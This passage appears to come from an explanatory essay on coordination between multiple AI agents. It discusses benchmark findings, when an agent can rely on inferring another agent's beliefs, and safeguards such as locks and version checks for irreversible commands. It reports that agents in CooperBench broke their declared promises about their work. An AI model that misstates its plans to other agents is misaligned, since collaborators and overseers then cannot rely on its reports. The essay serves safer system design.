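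Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Developers teach models to doubt claims the models can't check, but an agent working on a separate copy of the code has to rely on its partner's claims. The researchers recommend making these claims verifiable, for example by pasting in the exact definition of a function. They also recommend testing the combined code before declaring it safe.

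MAST and CooperBench probably disagree because they cover different kinds of work. Many of the systems in MAST give agents fixed roles, so an agent can often do its part without knowing much about the others. CooperBench deliberately gives two agents overlapping work, where Leveson would expect the most trouble. Its agents also work in separate copies, which makes the task harder because they can't look at each other's changes as they could in a shared folder. It tested models from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. CooperBench is therefore better evidence about what goes wrong when agents share control than about how often agents fail in general.

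### When inference is good enough

The case for relying on inference is strongest when a mistake does little harm and a complete log exists. If asking B always reveals the truth and A infers correctly 94.7% of the time, asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would set the agents back more than about 19 times as much as the question would. At 99.4% accuracy, the threshold is about 167 times. Two agents editing a document with a full version history can therefore mostly infer what the other knows and undo the occasional mistake. Constant confirmations would slow them down and fill their contexts with messages of little value.

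By the same calculation, A should confirm before running a command that is hard to reverse. Deleting a production database can easily be thousands of times worse than asking a question. Also, the accuracy figures come from stories with complete records and explicit rules about who can see what. In real projects, agents take actions they don't log and developers leave rules unstated, so A should expect to be less accurate.

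But confirmation takes time. The Boeing's crew needed 23 seconds to report its descent because one pilot was flying alone and the radio channel was busy, and even then the controller didn't hear the report. If two agents have only seconds to act, they need a rule, set before the emergency, about whose command takes priority. A developer can also avoid the problem by letting only one agent send commands to the process while the others send requests to that agent.

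Inferring what another agent believes is useful even when the inference is not enough to justify a command. An agent that suspects another's belief is out of date can ask about it, warn the other agent about the specific mistake, and notice when a confirmation makes no sense. For irreversible commands to a shared process, though, the evidence favours relying on confirmed state rather than on guesses by even the best current models, preferably with software that blocks the command if the confirmation is missing.

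### Beliefs, intentions and current state

How much A can safely infer also depends on what it needs to know. The evidence is best for beliefs. Given a full record, the strongest models can identify almost perfectly who knows what, though they do worse when they take part in the events and have to find out what the others have seen. A can also often make B's false belief harmless, for example by leaving a link at the old path when it moves a file.

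Intentions are harder to infer. Models often misjudged negotiators' priorities even with the full transcript, and many different goals can explain the same action. B can declare its intention, but agents in CooperBench broke their promises, so A should treat the declaration as a forecast that may be wrong. If B's plan matters for safety, a lock that stops other agents from changing a file until B has finished is more dependable than B's promise to edit only that file.

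Theory-of-mind tests rarely cover the rest of an agent's current state, such as its permissions or a command that is still running, so there is little evidence that models can infer it. A log may not show this state, because an unfinished command has not yet produced a result. But state is often the easiest of the three to confirm, since the surrounding software can report running commands and file versions without querying the model. In the example of the moved configuration file, B's tool could block a write unless the file at that path is still the version B last read. B would then discover the move before doing any damage, even if A had never considered what B believed.
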